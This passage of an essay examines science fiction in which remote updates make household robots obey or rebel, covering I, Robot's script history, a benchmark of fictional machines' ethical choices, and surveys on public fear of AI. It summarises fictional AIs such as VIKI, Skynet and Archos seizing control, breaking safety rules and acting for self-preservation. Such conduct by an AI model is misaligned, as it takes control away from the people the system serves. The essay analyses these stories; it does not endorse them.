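Neither reading has much to do with the update. The NS-5s make no demands of their own while VIKI directs them, and the question of freeing them comes up only after the link has ended.

### Servants who change sides

That is a general weakness of the view. It works well for stories in which an update frees the robots, such as *Humans* or *Day Zero*, where families own beings that think and feel, but badly for stories in which an update commands them. An NS-5 enforcing a curfew looks more like a member of a slave patrol than a rebel slave. According to Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, a review of the book that contains Dihal's chapter, the historian E. R. Truitt finds the same use for artificial servants in medieval writing, which imagined them spying and policing boundaries for the powerful.

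A defender could answer that slave owners feared outsiders too. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to slaves of rebel masters if they would fight for the British. In 1835 a crowd in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets that had come by post. In both cases owners feared that a message from far away would turn their servants against them, which is close to the update plot. But the people who ran to Dunmore's lines decided to go, while the robots in *Gog* make no decision when the signal reaches them. The history explains why an owner would fear the message, but the second view is still needed to explain robots that simply obey it.

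If these stories express owners' fear, people who do not see themselves as owners should feel it less. Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, gives the example of "Clear" (1983), a track by the Detroit duo Cybotron in which the machines take over, erase everything human and clear the way for "a brand-new day". Mudede hears the track as a celebration and discusses it alongside a reggae lyric about remembering slavery. One song is little evidence about audiences, but the first view gives no reason to expect a song like this.

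A recent staging shows how easily an interpretation can overlook the servants. Ella Road's *Robota*, a reworking of *R.U.R.*, opened in Oxford in July 2026. BroadwayWorld's *Headlong's ROBOTA in Rehearsal at Oxford* (2026) describes workers "built to serve, programmed to obey" who begin to dream of freedom. The critic in WhatsOnStage's *Headlong’s Robota* thought a debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence had replaced Čapek's communist symbolism, and found the robots' free will their most disturbing trait. The publicity fits the fourth view, while the review fits the first.

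### A person or a symbol?

If the robot stands for a slave, it is hard to see why the story needs a robot. Brayton raises a related objection to reading the pale androids in *Blade Runner* as African slaves. He says this reading reduces blackness to a condition of permanent oppression and ignores the androids' whiteness.

Enslaved people wanted to be free before anyone enslaved them, whereas a manufacturer can decide what a robot wants. The comparison with slavery is therefore weak for Asimov's robots, but much stronger for Murderbot and the robots of *Day Zero*, who have wishes of their own.

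Dihal replies that the robot can be both a symbol and a possible person. She takes the machine's claim to freedom seriously in its own right, and also thinks these stories offer a new way to consider how people enslave one another. Resenha Crítica describes her chapter as exploring the grey area between person and thing. Slave law put human beings in that area by treating them as property, so a character whose status is in doubt is more than a stand-in for somebody else. This answers the objection for stories in which the robot has a mind, but it doesn't answer Brayton's complaint about race.

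The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts the word "slave" for robots and argues on Imaginary Worlds that people should embrace robot slaves, provided that the robots are not self-aware. The manufacturers in the third series of *Humans* adopt the same policy and bring out a new orange-eyed model that is not conscious. The journalist Erik Sofge, also on Imaginary Worlds, worries that any relationship of master and servant will change the master for the worse. He may be right even if the servant feels nothing, so his worry is a reason to be uneasy about owning such a robot. But it is no reason to fear the robot's next update, because a machine that feels nothing has no desire for revenge.

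## Fifth view: the plot is a storytelling device

A sceptic can accept every plot summary so far and still deny that the stories express any particular fear. Writers need something to go wrong, and a remote update makes a lot go wrong quickly. On this view, an explanation of why the NS-5s turn on Chicago in *I, Robot* should consider what the plot required before what the public feared.

### What an update does for a writer

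When a film establishes early on that robots cannot hurt people, viewers can usually expect one of them to do so. The television series *Murderbot* makes fun of this convention, and the joke depends on viewers distrusting such assurances. Theme Ontology records that in the space opera Murderbot likes to watch, a navigation robot assures the crew that she could never endanger their lives, then dooms them in revenge for the loss of her memories of a former lover.

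Critics know it too. In Lightspeed's *Book Review* of *Day Zero*, Chris Kluwe mentions in passing that everything soon goes horribly wrong, "as naturally happens in books about robots". He recommends the novel to people who like breaking Asimov's Three Laws. (Its author, C. Robert Cargill, also co-wrote the film *Doctor Strange*, so he has had practice in placing a disaster where a plot needs one, though that proves nothing about this book.)

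A fault can explain why one robot breaks the rule, but a writer who wants an uprising has to explain why thousands break it in the same week, and an update does that in a sentence. An update can also make the ending easier to write. A detective can't shoot every robot in Chicago, but if they all depend on one computer, he can defeat them by reaching it.

Even the Three Laws may owe something to an editor's sense of what stories need. Jeff Vintar, who wrote the script that became *I, Robot*, told Bullard and Weiss in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation* that the laws were the idea of John W. Campbell, the editor of Astounding Science Fiction. According to Vintar, Campbell thought Asimov's stories needed something more. Asimov also credited Campbell, although Campbell insisted that he had only found the laws in what Asimov had already written.

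### How *I, Robot* acquired an uprising

The film began as "Hardwired", a murder mystery that had nothing to do with Asimov. Vintar sold it to Disney in 1995, as he explains in *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (Screenwriter's Utopia, 2004). The only human in the story is a detective, who investigates a death on one floor of a building. The suspects are all robots, cyborgs, computers or holograms. Disney moved the story to a space station to explain why it was so confined. In the last Disney draft Vintar saw, marines on their way to kill a monster had replaced the detective.

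Fox took an interest around 1999, and in the spring of 2000 Vintar and the director, Alex Proyas, worked out a version set in a city. Fox then acquired Asimov's collection and asked whether "Hardwired" could become *I, Robot*. According to Screenwriter's Utopia, Vintar turned his female lead, a security officer called Flynn, into the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. He also renamed the company and added the Three Laws. "That is really it," he says. The Three Laws, which the whole film is about breaking, were therefore added because the studio had bought a title.

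Vintar's draft of August 2002 includes the laws but no uprising. The computer Hector murders the scientist by dividing the work among several robots. One tilts the victim's head back, another opens his mouth and another puts the gun in his hand, so no single robot kills him and none breaks the First Law. The ordinary robots in the building obey the laws throughout. At the climax, the killing machine lifts Spooner off his feet and is about to kill him. A hundred of the ordinary robots repeat that a human being is in danger, then pour into Hector's control room and pull the machine apart.

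In the finished film, that crowd of new robots is on the other side. The sources do not establish who made this change. Vintar says that the screenwriter Akiva Goldsman, who joined the project with Will Smith, enlarged the story so that the heroes were saving the world instead of just solving a murder. CINEMORE's *Born from the fusion of the original script for I, Robot* (2019) says that Goldsman mainly changed the characters, for example by giving Spooner a father who lost his job to a robot. The studio also contributed to the change, because it wanted VIKI in place of the smiling Hector. Vintar told Bullard and Weiss that this replacement "still breaks my heart".

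Money seems to have pushed the film in the same direction. Vintar had fought for years to keep a scene in which Sonny hides among identical robots. The scene had about 50 robots, and the number rose to 1,000 when Smith signed on. In the late 1970s, Harlan Ellison had written a script much closer to Asimov, with several of the stories as flashbacks. Ellison remembered it as close to unfilmable, according to /Film's *Isaac Asimov Collaborated With A Sci-Fi Legend On An Unfilmable I, Robot*. The released film had an army, and *The Past, Present and Future of 'I Robot'* (Ulaby, 2004), a report for American public radio, places it firmly in Hollywood's tradition of big summer films.

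This history is good evidence that nobody set out to make a film about remote updates, but weaker evidence that the film expresses no fear. Fox could have made the threat bigger in other ways, as Disney's monster shows, but it chose household robots on a company network. With about $120 million at stake, it presumably expected a large audience to find them frightening.

The central machine's motive is also older than the spectacle. Hector predicts that people and machines will merge within about four hundred years and that humanity as we know it will then cease to exist. He says he is "programmed to serve the human race" and cannot allow this, so he kills the man whose work is bringing it closer. The third view, that people fear a safety rule applied too far, therefore fits the script before there was any uprising in it. (Vintar is not a neutral witness, either. He gave the 2004 interview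 before he had seen the final cut, and he had reason to stress how much of his own story survived.)

### Is the robot a metaphor?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who specialises in science fiction, gives a different reason not to take the robots literally. She thinks such stories do have a meaning, but often one that isn't about technology. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she interprets Skynet, the murderous defence computer of the *Terminator* films, as a symbol of any system of government that crushes people and permits no opposition. The 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaces the human rulers of Aldous Huxley's novel with an artificial intelligence called Indra. Hermann suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would also put an artificial intelligence in place of the court that prosecutes Josef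 K. without telling him why.

She also argues that literal readings draw attention away from present risks. In an article in the journal AI & Society, she contrasts the conscious machines that fiction needs for drama with what governments and companies already do with artificial intelligence, such as surveillance and discrimination. She is more guarded in the 2024 essay, where she treats it as a matter of debate whether warnings about extinction distract people from privacy, copyright and working conditions.

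Other papers go further. *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* considers a film in which robots do the household chores and the hero has to overcome his prejudice against them, a fair description of *I, Robot*. The paper denies that such a film is about robots and says the robots represent underprivileged people. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world, and traces the idea that artificial intelligence threatens human existence back to fiction.

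Hermann's account supports the sceptic only in part. If a computer can replace Kafka's judges without changing the story much, the computer is a prop. But a reader who accepts the account still finds in the story a fear of power that nobody can appeal to. This is close to the second view and fixes a weakness in it. VIKI takes orders from nobody, so she was hard to explain as a fear of human controllers. If she stands for a government or an institution, it no longer matters that no person is in charge of her.

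The metaphor leaves out the robot's place in the home, though. If human police enforced VIKI's curfew, the film would still be about unaccountable power, but the threat would no longer come from the servant who was making a pie in the kitchen the day before. The worry that such stories distract from corporate power also seems weaker for this plot than for stories about machines that become conscious. Someone who took *I, Robot* literally might conclude that a company should not have a permanent connection to everyone's household robot, which is a concern about that power.

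### What a count of stories can show

Counting how often the plot appears in each decade could help test the sceptic's case. If writers use it only because it is convenient, it should have been about as common in the 1950s as it is now, whereas a fear of updates should have made it more common once products began to update themselves. No such count seems to exist. The closest data set was made by two researchers at Google DeepMind and one at Princeton to test whether current language models would choose better than fictional machines do.

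Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, built it in four steps:

1. They asked a language model to list every science fiction source in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It produced 824 titles, including 95 scientific books.
2. For each title, the model recalled the moments at which the machine makes a decision.
3. For each moment, the model described the situation and what the machine did, and invented better and worse alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.
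4. Three people judged the answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable.

The model worked entirely from memory and made mistakes. For example, it wrote that Skynet launches its nuclear strike to preserve the planet, but in *The Terminator* Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement in only 21.2 per cent of cases, while random answers would score about 52 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79.4 per cent without any written rules and up to 95.8 per cent with them. One of the rule sets that reached 95.8 per cent was a version of Asimov's Three Laws that the model had amended. With those amended laws, the score fell to 45.0 per cent when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. These scores measure how the model labelled written answers, not how a robot would behave.

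The 21.2 per cent figure comes from only six works, so it is weak evidence about science fiction as a whole. The works are *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*, which is a philosophy book. The figure includes only the answers on which all three people agreed. If each question contributes at most one decision, the only fraction that rounds to 21.2 per cent is 7 out of 33.

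The longer list has a different problem. The researchers asked for machines that behave well or badly, so a story in which a robot quietly does the washing up had little chance of getting in. A language model also remembers best what people have written about most, and people write more about robots that kill. Suppose that there are 1,000 robot stories and that the robot turns on people in 100 of them. If the model recalls 80 of those 100 but only 90 of the other 900, betrayal makes up 47 per cent of its list and 10 per cent of the real total. (The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is not in much doubt.)

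Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model tag the reasons for bad decisions at 13,058 moments in 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted directives (14.8 per cent) and utilitarian calculation (14.6 per cent), while self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent. No tag in the top ten covers a machine that somebody else has taken over. Because the model was tagging reasons, it could easily miss the robots in *Gog*, which have none. The figures therefore support the third view over the first less than they first appear to. The researchers warn that writers are probably influenced by "the need to make interesting experiences people are willing to pay for", which is roughly the sceptic's point.

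The obvious catalogue to check is Theme Ontology's page on AI safeguards. People compiled it, so it should avoid the problem of a model's memory, but its eight entries are too few to show how common the update plot is. Three of them are for episodes of *Real Humans* and two are for *Murderbot*. The page gives Asimov's laws as its example of a safeguard but lists no story by Asimov, and it omits both *I, Robot* and *Day Zero*.

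### Twelve stories compared

The stories in the earlier sections can at least show which combinations occur. The last column is relevant to the sceptic's claim that the plot gives the hero something to destroy.

| Work | Who makes the change | How | Frees or commands | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | The company's physiologist | Secret changes to new robots in the factory | Frees a few, who command the rest | No single act |
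| *Gog* (1954) | Enemy agents | Radio signals from an aircraft | Commands | Shooting down the aircraft |
| *The Invisible Boy* (1957) | A supercomputer | Control of one robot | Commands | Defeating the computer |
| *Patlabor* (1989) | The system's programmer | Code hidden in an official upgrade | Commands | Destroying the Ark before the storm |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | VIKI | A permanent network link | Commands | Destroying VIKI |
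| *Robopocalypse* (2011) | Archos | A virus | Commands | Destroying Archos |
| *Real Humans* (2012) | Leo | Disabling one robot's constraints | Unclear | Restoring the constraints |
| *Humans* (2015 to 2018) | Niska, then Mattie | Code sent to many robots | Frees | No single act |
| *Westworld* (2016) | The park's co-founder | An update on company premises | Frees, at least in part | No single act |
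| *All Systems Red* (2017) | A rival survey team | A module pushed in by hand | Commands | Removing the module |
| *Day Zero* (2021) | An unknown sender | A software update to every robot | Frees | No single act |
| *Alien: Romulus* (2024) | Rain, with a company module | A module pushed in by hand | Commands | Removing the module |

Seven of the changes command the robots, four free them, and one is unclear. Commands from people or companies, as in *Gog*, *Patlabor*, *All Systems Red* and *Alien: Romulus*, favour the second view. *Real Humans* also favours it, since the danger to the neighbours comes from what an owner wants. A command from a machine favours the first view if the machine chose its own goal, as Archos did, and the third if it is acting on a safety rule, as VIKI says she is.

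Stories in which freed robots have a grievance support the fourth view, which covers *R.U.R.*, *Westworld* and perhaps *Humans*. *Day Zero* fits mainly under the first view, and Buckmire (2022), in *Book Review*, also remarks that robots in the same household make different decisions.

The fifth view fits the stories in the upper half of the table well. All seven stories with a command have something that the heroes can destroy or remove. This is partly true by definition, because a command has to reach the robot from somewhere. But none of the four stories in which the update frees the robots has an off switch, and a writer who only wanted a tidy ending would have no reason to free them. Kluwe points out that *Day Zero* has "no fancy Macguffin" for its heroes to destroy. Several stories in the table also change only one robot or a handful, so the convenience of turning a great many robots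 at once doesn't explain them. Each convenience explains only some of the plots.

The totals are weak evidence. The earlier sections discuss these works because each one illustrates a view well, so the selection already reflects the interpretations it would have to test. Replacing *Gog*, *The Invisible Boy* and *Patlabor* with three stories about awakened robots would turn the seven-to-four majority for commands into a four-to-seven minority. A fair test would start from a list drawn up without looking at the plots, such as every robot story in one magazine over thirty years. At least two people would then code the stories separately, including those in which the safety rule holds and nothing much happens.

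### Why the convention lasts

Defenders of the other views can reply that writers keep a convention only while audiences find it believable, although audiences do accept spaceships that roar in a vacuum. They do not have to believe that household robots exist, only that something they rely on could turn against them in this way. Writers seem to make that easier to believe by using familiar technology. *Gog* used radio, *Patlabor* used an operating system and *I, Robot* used a network link, all of which their first audiences knew.

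The reply may also be circular. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) grants that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications, but argues that science fiction is also what makes such scenarios seem plausible. If people find the plot believable because they have seen it so often, its survival is weak evidence of what they feared beforehand.

Still, parts of a story can become more believable without the writer's help. The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* says that one part of the film has "aged remarkably well": the suspicion that the robot company's owner, the richest man on Earth, might not have humanity's best interests at heart. The critic found this suspicion more convincing with time, even though the film clears the owner of the murder and the uprising.

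## Whether audiences hold these fears, and whether stories teach them

A film about household robots may play on a fear its audience already has, give them a new one, or simply entertain them. Surveys give some idea of what people fear, but it is much harder to find out whether fiction caused those fears, because nearly everyone a researcher could ask grew up with robot stories.

No researcher seems to have asked people directly about a household robot whose priorities were changed remotely. The evidence comes from related questions about computers that become too powerful, robots that care for older people, and weapons that choose their own targets.

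### What people say they worry about

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked an online panel in the United Kingdom about eight statements on artificial intelligence. A market research firm ran the survey for the BBC, and 1,078 people completed it. The statements came from Cave and Dihal's four pairs of hopes and fears, but respondents saw them one at a time in random order.

| Statement, shortened | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
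|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: we rely too much on machines, and they replace people | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

"Concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale, "excited" means 8 to 10, and scores of 4 to 7 count as neither. People who had not heard of artificial intelligence skipped these questions, so the percentages seem to describe about 920 people, not all 1,078.

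Forty-five per cent of respondents were worried by the "uprising" statement, that AI might enable computers to "become more powerful than us". Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. "Uprising" is the researchers' label, and the statement does not mention robots, injury, safety rules or anyone changing those rules remotely. It is therefore hard to say what respondents were worried about. One person may have pictured a machine with a will of its own, and another a bank where nobody can challenge the computers' decisions. The 45 per cent figure gives some general support to the first view, that people fear a machine that chooses for itself, but it does not measure fear of altered robots.

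Other answers in the survey better fit the second view, that people fear whoever controls the machine. Cave and colleagues had classed smarter weapons for "our" military as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned about them as were excited. The researchers suggest that people may not identify with their own military, or may feel they have no control over it. And 61.8 per cent disagreed that they could influence how artificial intelligence develops. Asked why, some said that businesses or governments were in control. One wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". Others said that nobody would listen to a person of eighty, or that technology advances whatever anyone does. The customers in *I, Robot* ought to feel similarly powerless once they have accepted VIKI's permanent link, although feeling powerless is different from fearing that a company will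 turn a robot against its owner.

The evidence is thinner for robots in the home. *Senior citizens may accept robot helpers, but fear robot masters* (2016) describes interviews with 45 people aged 65 to 95 at a senior citizens' centre in Pennsylvania. They felt most comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers, and seemed less willing to use a robot that makes its own decisions without waiting for a command. The researcher S. Shyam Sundar told Penn State, his university, that they worry about losing "control over social order" to robots. This fits the first view, since the robot's freedom to act put people off. It also partly fits the fourth view, that the stories are about servants and masters. The interviewees wanted robots to remain servants, but nothing in the published account suggests that they thought a robot would have good reason to rebel.

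A larger American survey casts doubt on that other half of the fourth view. In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 people to tick everything that artificial intelligence can do. Of these, 228 ticked "take over the world" and only 87 ticked "feel emotion". Even if all 87 also ticked the takeover, at least 141 people thought that machines could take over the world without feeling anything, and so without wanting revenge, though they may have thought that machines would acquire feelings later. More people, 532, ticked "run surveillance on people", which is closer to a fear of whoever is watching.

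The same survey included a question about whether people would be comfortable with an artificial intelligence as a caretaker for themselves or a loved one, a role much like Pounce's in *Day Zero*. About 51 per cent said no and 26 per cent said yes. Respondents were not asked why. A parent might refuse because the machine could decide to hurt the child, because its maker could alter it, or because a machine cannot love anybody.

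### Newer surveys and older answers

Many people have since experienced artificial intelligence for themselves through chatbots, so answers from 2019 and 2020 may be out of date. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of 4,260 researchers, surveyed in the summer of 2024, with those of the British public, taken from national surveys of 2023. More of the public (28 per cent) than of the researchers (9 per cent) thought the risks of artificial intelligence outweighed its benefits.

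The two groups agreed much more about which harms to expect. Both ranked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime highest. In all three, the danger comes largely from what people do with the technology. The public ranked worse customer service next, a harm that films don't seem to treat as a threat.

The researchers also answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, and another 3.9 per cent named the concentration of power in a few hands. Existential risk, which includes machines taking over, accounted for 3.4 per cent, and keeping artificial intelligence under control and in line with human values for 4.0 per cent. One researcher wrote that they were worried about people deploying much stupider systems for their own benefit, not about a rogue machine like Skynet. These answers support the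 second view more than the first. They come from specialists, though, and most of the audience for *I, Robot* were not specialists. O'Donovan and colleagues openly criticise the attention that extinction gets, which may have affected their categories, although they publish all of them with examples.

They also summarise two surveys from 2025. The Pew Research Center found that American experts were more optimistic than the public but that both wanted more regulation. In the other, 41 per cent of scientists and about 21 per cent of the public saw both high risks and high benefits in artificial intelligence. People can therefore want a robot and worry about it at the same time, as most families in these stories do before the update.

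None of these surveys tests the third view, that people fear a safety rule applied too far. To test it, researchers would have to ask whether people worry about a machine that protects them more than they want. The closest published questions are about surveillance.

### Do people who watch more robot films fear robots more?

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films had less negative attitudes to robots. They questioned 287 people, 132 at a London cinema event and 155 online. Each person ticked which of twelve robot films they had seen and filled in a standard eleven-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The correlation was −0.281, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes (0.281 squared is 0.079). If stories teach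 people to fear robots, the opposite result might be expected.

Riek and colleagues sorted the films by whether they showed robots in a good or a bad light. Three of the positive ones, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each associated with slightly warmer attitudes. *I, Robot*, which they counted as negative, had no significant effect. This may be partly because viewers disagree about whether the film's portrayal is negative. When Nader and colleagues asked about the artificial intelligence in *I, Robot*, 45 per cent called the portrayal a mix of positive and negative, 23 per cent called it positive and 20 per cent negative. The film has both VIKI and Sonny in it, and viewers may differ in which one they remember.

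Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, got a similar result when they asked 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, to recall films with robots in them. Those who recalled more were less anxious about robots. The films recalled most often included *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. T. Franklin Waddell told Penn State that the result held "regardless of the robot's characteristics", which he called one of the most surprising findings.

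There are at least three ways to explain a correlation like this:

- The films make people warmer towards robots. Riek and colleagues mention the psychologist Gordon Allport's theory that contact with an unfamiliar group reduces hostility to it, and a film may count as a sort of contact.
- People who already like robots choose to watch films about them.
- Something else, such as an interest in technology, leads people both to watch the films and to like robots.

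Neither study can tell these apart. Riek and colleagues admit that science fiction fans may be more ready than others to imagine living with robots. Nearly half of their sample had bought tickets to a secret screening, which turned out to be *Blade Runner*, and had come in costume, so they were not typical cinemagoers.

Relying on recall is also a problem, because people who are relaxed about robots may find it easier to think of robot films, whatever they have actually watched. Green reports in *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* that 160 of Sundar's participants named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three, the maximum. All 379 participants named at least one film, so the study compares people who recalled one with people who recalled two or three, and doesn't cover people who never see such films.

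People who watch more science fiction also tend to be more enthusiastic about inventions unrelated to household robots. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more of it were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to computers and to make other planets habitable, although films and television series show both going badly wrong. Support was even more strongly associated with following science and technology news. Respondents were again surveyed only once, so their enthusiasm may have come before the viewing.

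These results seem to count against the idea that robot films simply frighten people. They are less relevant to the update plot than they appear, because that plot depends on people trusting their robots. The families in *I, Robot* would probably report very positive attitudes to robots on a questionnaire, but people who feel warmly towards a robot can still dread an update its maker might send overnight.

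### Where people get their ideas, and what they find realistic

Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about artificial intelligence. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. However, most people named more than one source, so there was no group who knew about AI only from films.

Whether people found the films realistic did seem to matter. Nader and colleagues report that those who did were 1.3 times more likely to believe in a possible takeover, with a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern. Their published counts give weaker evidence. Of the 455 people who thought entertainment was realistic about artificial intelligence, 108 (24 per cent) believed in a possible takeover. Of the 175 who thought it was unrealistic, 33 (19 per cent) did. A standard chi-square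 test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The p-value of 0.005 presumably comes from a test that also included the many people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

Even a solid link between the two beliefs would not show which came first. Someone who already thinks machines could take over has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. People who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about the future of artificial intelligence, so finding it realistic did not simply go with fear.

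### What happens when researchers choose the story

An experiment can avoid the problem of people choosing what they watch, because the researcher assigns it at random. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief makes friends with the service robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about a man who says he has built a time machine. After excluding people who missed the second part of the study or already knew one of the films, the researchers had 56 students, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21.

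The students who saw the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what a care robot is, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 of a point immediately after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

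Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect more. The film made the idea clearer, people with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own lives, and people who felt that were more willing to use one. Only the first step is an experimental result, because the researchers assigned the film at random. The other two are correlations, because they did not control how clear the idea was to each person. The researchers suggest that clarity may also have put some students off, which would help explain the small overall effect.

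The sample was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With about 28 people in each group, d is roughly 0.75, so the experiment would probably have missed anything less than a large effect. The robot in the film was also friendly. The result suggests that one story can give people a clearer picture of a robot for at least two weeks, but that this picture does not determine whether they want one.

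Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, two American political scientists, ran a much larger test, which they describe on the politics website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, and varied whether the question called these weapons "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen, putting this question before the one about weapons for half the sample and after it for the other half. Neither change made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. The researchers published the full results in 2018.

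People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, opposed the weapons more, and even more strongly if the questions about films came first. The link with viewing is another correlation, but the order of the questions was random, so reminding people of the films seems to have affected their answers, though only among the keenest viewers. The result also runs opposite to the finding of Riek and colleagues. Both can be true, since a person may like a film robot such as WALL-E and still oppose arming robots.

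Young and Carpenter's result does not clearly favour the first view or the second, because an autonomous weapon could frighten people either by deciding whom to kill or by being something an army can send in the tens of thousands. Few people gave science fiction as their reason for opposing the weapons, and the researchers conclude that most opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves.

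In a more recent experiment, wording had about as little effect on people's opinions of artificial intelligence. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States articles about the technology to read between January and May 2026, and analysed 815 responses. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as saying they "think", and others avoided this. The result counts slightly against the idea that people fear machines because writers make them sound alive, though the test lasted less than an hour and used no fiction.

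A separate group of 97 people rated the effect of artificial intelligence on society less favourably after reading articles that warned of catastrophe, and chance alone would be extremely unlikely to produce a drop that large. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions on testing differed before and after the reading, which may account for part of that shift. Even these explicit warnings had no clear effect on whether readers thought people might lose control of the machines. That fear is the closest to an uprising, so it matters most to the first view.

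### Knowing the plot without seeing the film

Interviews give a better idea of what people do with the stories they know. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half conducted in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. None of the students studied a technical subject, and 45 said they did not like science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with robots and artificial intelligence, likely or not, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

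Students easily imagined bad futures. They described people fighting robots or machines ruling as dictators, and many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Some gave only a title and expected the interviewer to know the rest. Their good futures were vaguer, with better healthcare and less housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and think it exists because films show many detailed disasters but few detailed improvements.

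Yet most of the students did not expect the disasters. They thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously, and they tended to place anything so dramatic one or two hundred years away. Several said a film needs conflict for anyone to watch it. This is the fifth view, that the plot is a storytelling device. A few had become more positive about artificial intelligence because the films seemed so relentlessly negative.

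The interviewers asked the students what they could imagine, so the answers are better evidence of which stories come readily to mind than of what the students fear. That limits how far the answers support the first view, even though machines with their own aims do most of the harm in the students' bad futures. Vicsek and Pinter share Hermann's concern that dramatic fiction distracts people from present risks. They add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. A story meant as a warning could then have the opposite effect. After chatbots arrived, the students relied more on their own experience and less on films.

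Interviews with 60 students in one city do not represent audiences in general, but they show a problem with every study that counts films. Fifty of the students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

If that is common, researchers have no unexposed group to compare with. Suppose robot films raised everyone's fear by the same amount, whether they watched the films or picked up the plots from friends and jokes. A survey comparing viewers with non-viewers would find no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the films had no effect. Experiments with a single film have the same problem, because they add one more robot story to the many that both groups already know. To measure the effect of years of exposure, researchers would have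 to follow people from childhood or find a country where these stories arrived late.

### An experiment on who sends the update

It may be very hard to establish whether fiction taught people their fears, but it should be fairly easy to find out which part of the update plot frightens them. A researcher could write versions of one short story that differ by only a sentence or two.

In the story, a household robot has looked after a girl for two years. It has a rule against harming people. An update arrives overnight, and in the morning the robot blocks the front door and grips her father's arm hard enough to bruise it. The versions differ in who sent the update:

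- the managers of the company that made the robot
- a government ministry
- a criminal who broke into the company's network
- the central computer that maintains the robots, although nobody told it to

The versions also differ in what the update does. In half of them, it orders the robot to keep everyone indoors. In the other half, it removes both the rule against harm and the duty to obey, and the robot itself decides to keep everyone indoors. That makes eight versions in all. A ninth group of readers would get a story in which the robot installs a routine update and opens the door as usual.

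With 200 readers for each version, comparing robots that the update commands with robots that it frees puts 800 readers on each side. By the rule of thumb, that gives a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. Comparing two senders puts 400 readers on each side, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The researcher should also check that readers noticed who sent the update and found it believable, because a criminal might frighten people more than a ministry just by being easier to picture. Ideally, the researcher would also repeat the test with several other stories, in case the result depends on something peculiar to this one.

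If people mainly fear a robot's own choices, the freed robots should frighten readers more than those following orders, and who sent the update should matter little. If people mainly fear whoever is in control, the sender should matter, especially when the robot is only following orders. Comparing the managers with the central computer as senders would also test the case of the general who sends Archos's commands, since only the mind behind the robot's behaviour changes.

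The researcher could then ask readers which of two robots they would rather have at home, one that never refuses an order or one that can refuse orders from outside the house. Readers who fear the robot's freedom should choose the first, and those who fear its obedience should choose the second. Hou and colleagues had participants rank the user, the developer and the system by responsibility for a harm, and the same ranking would work well here with the sender added.

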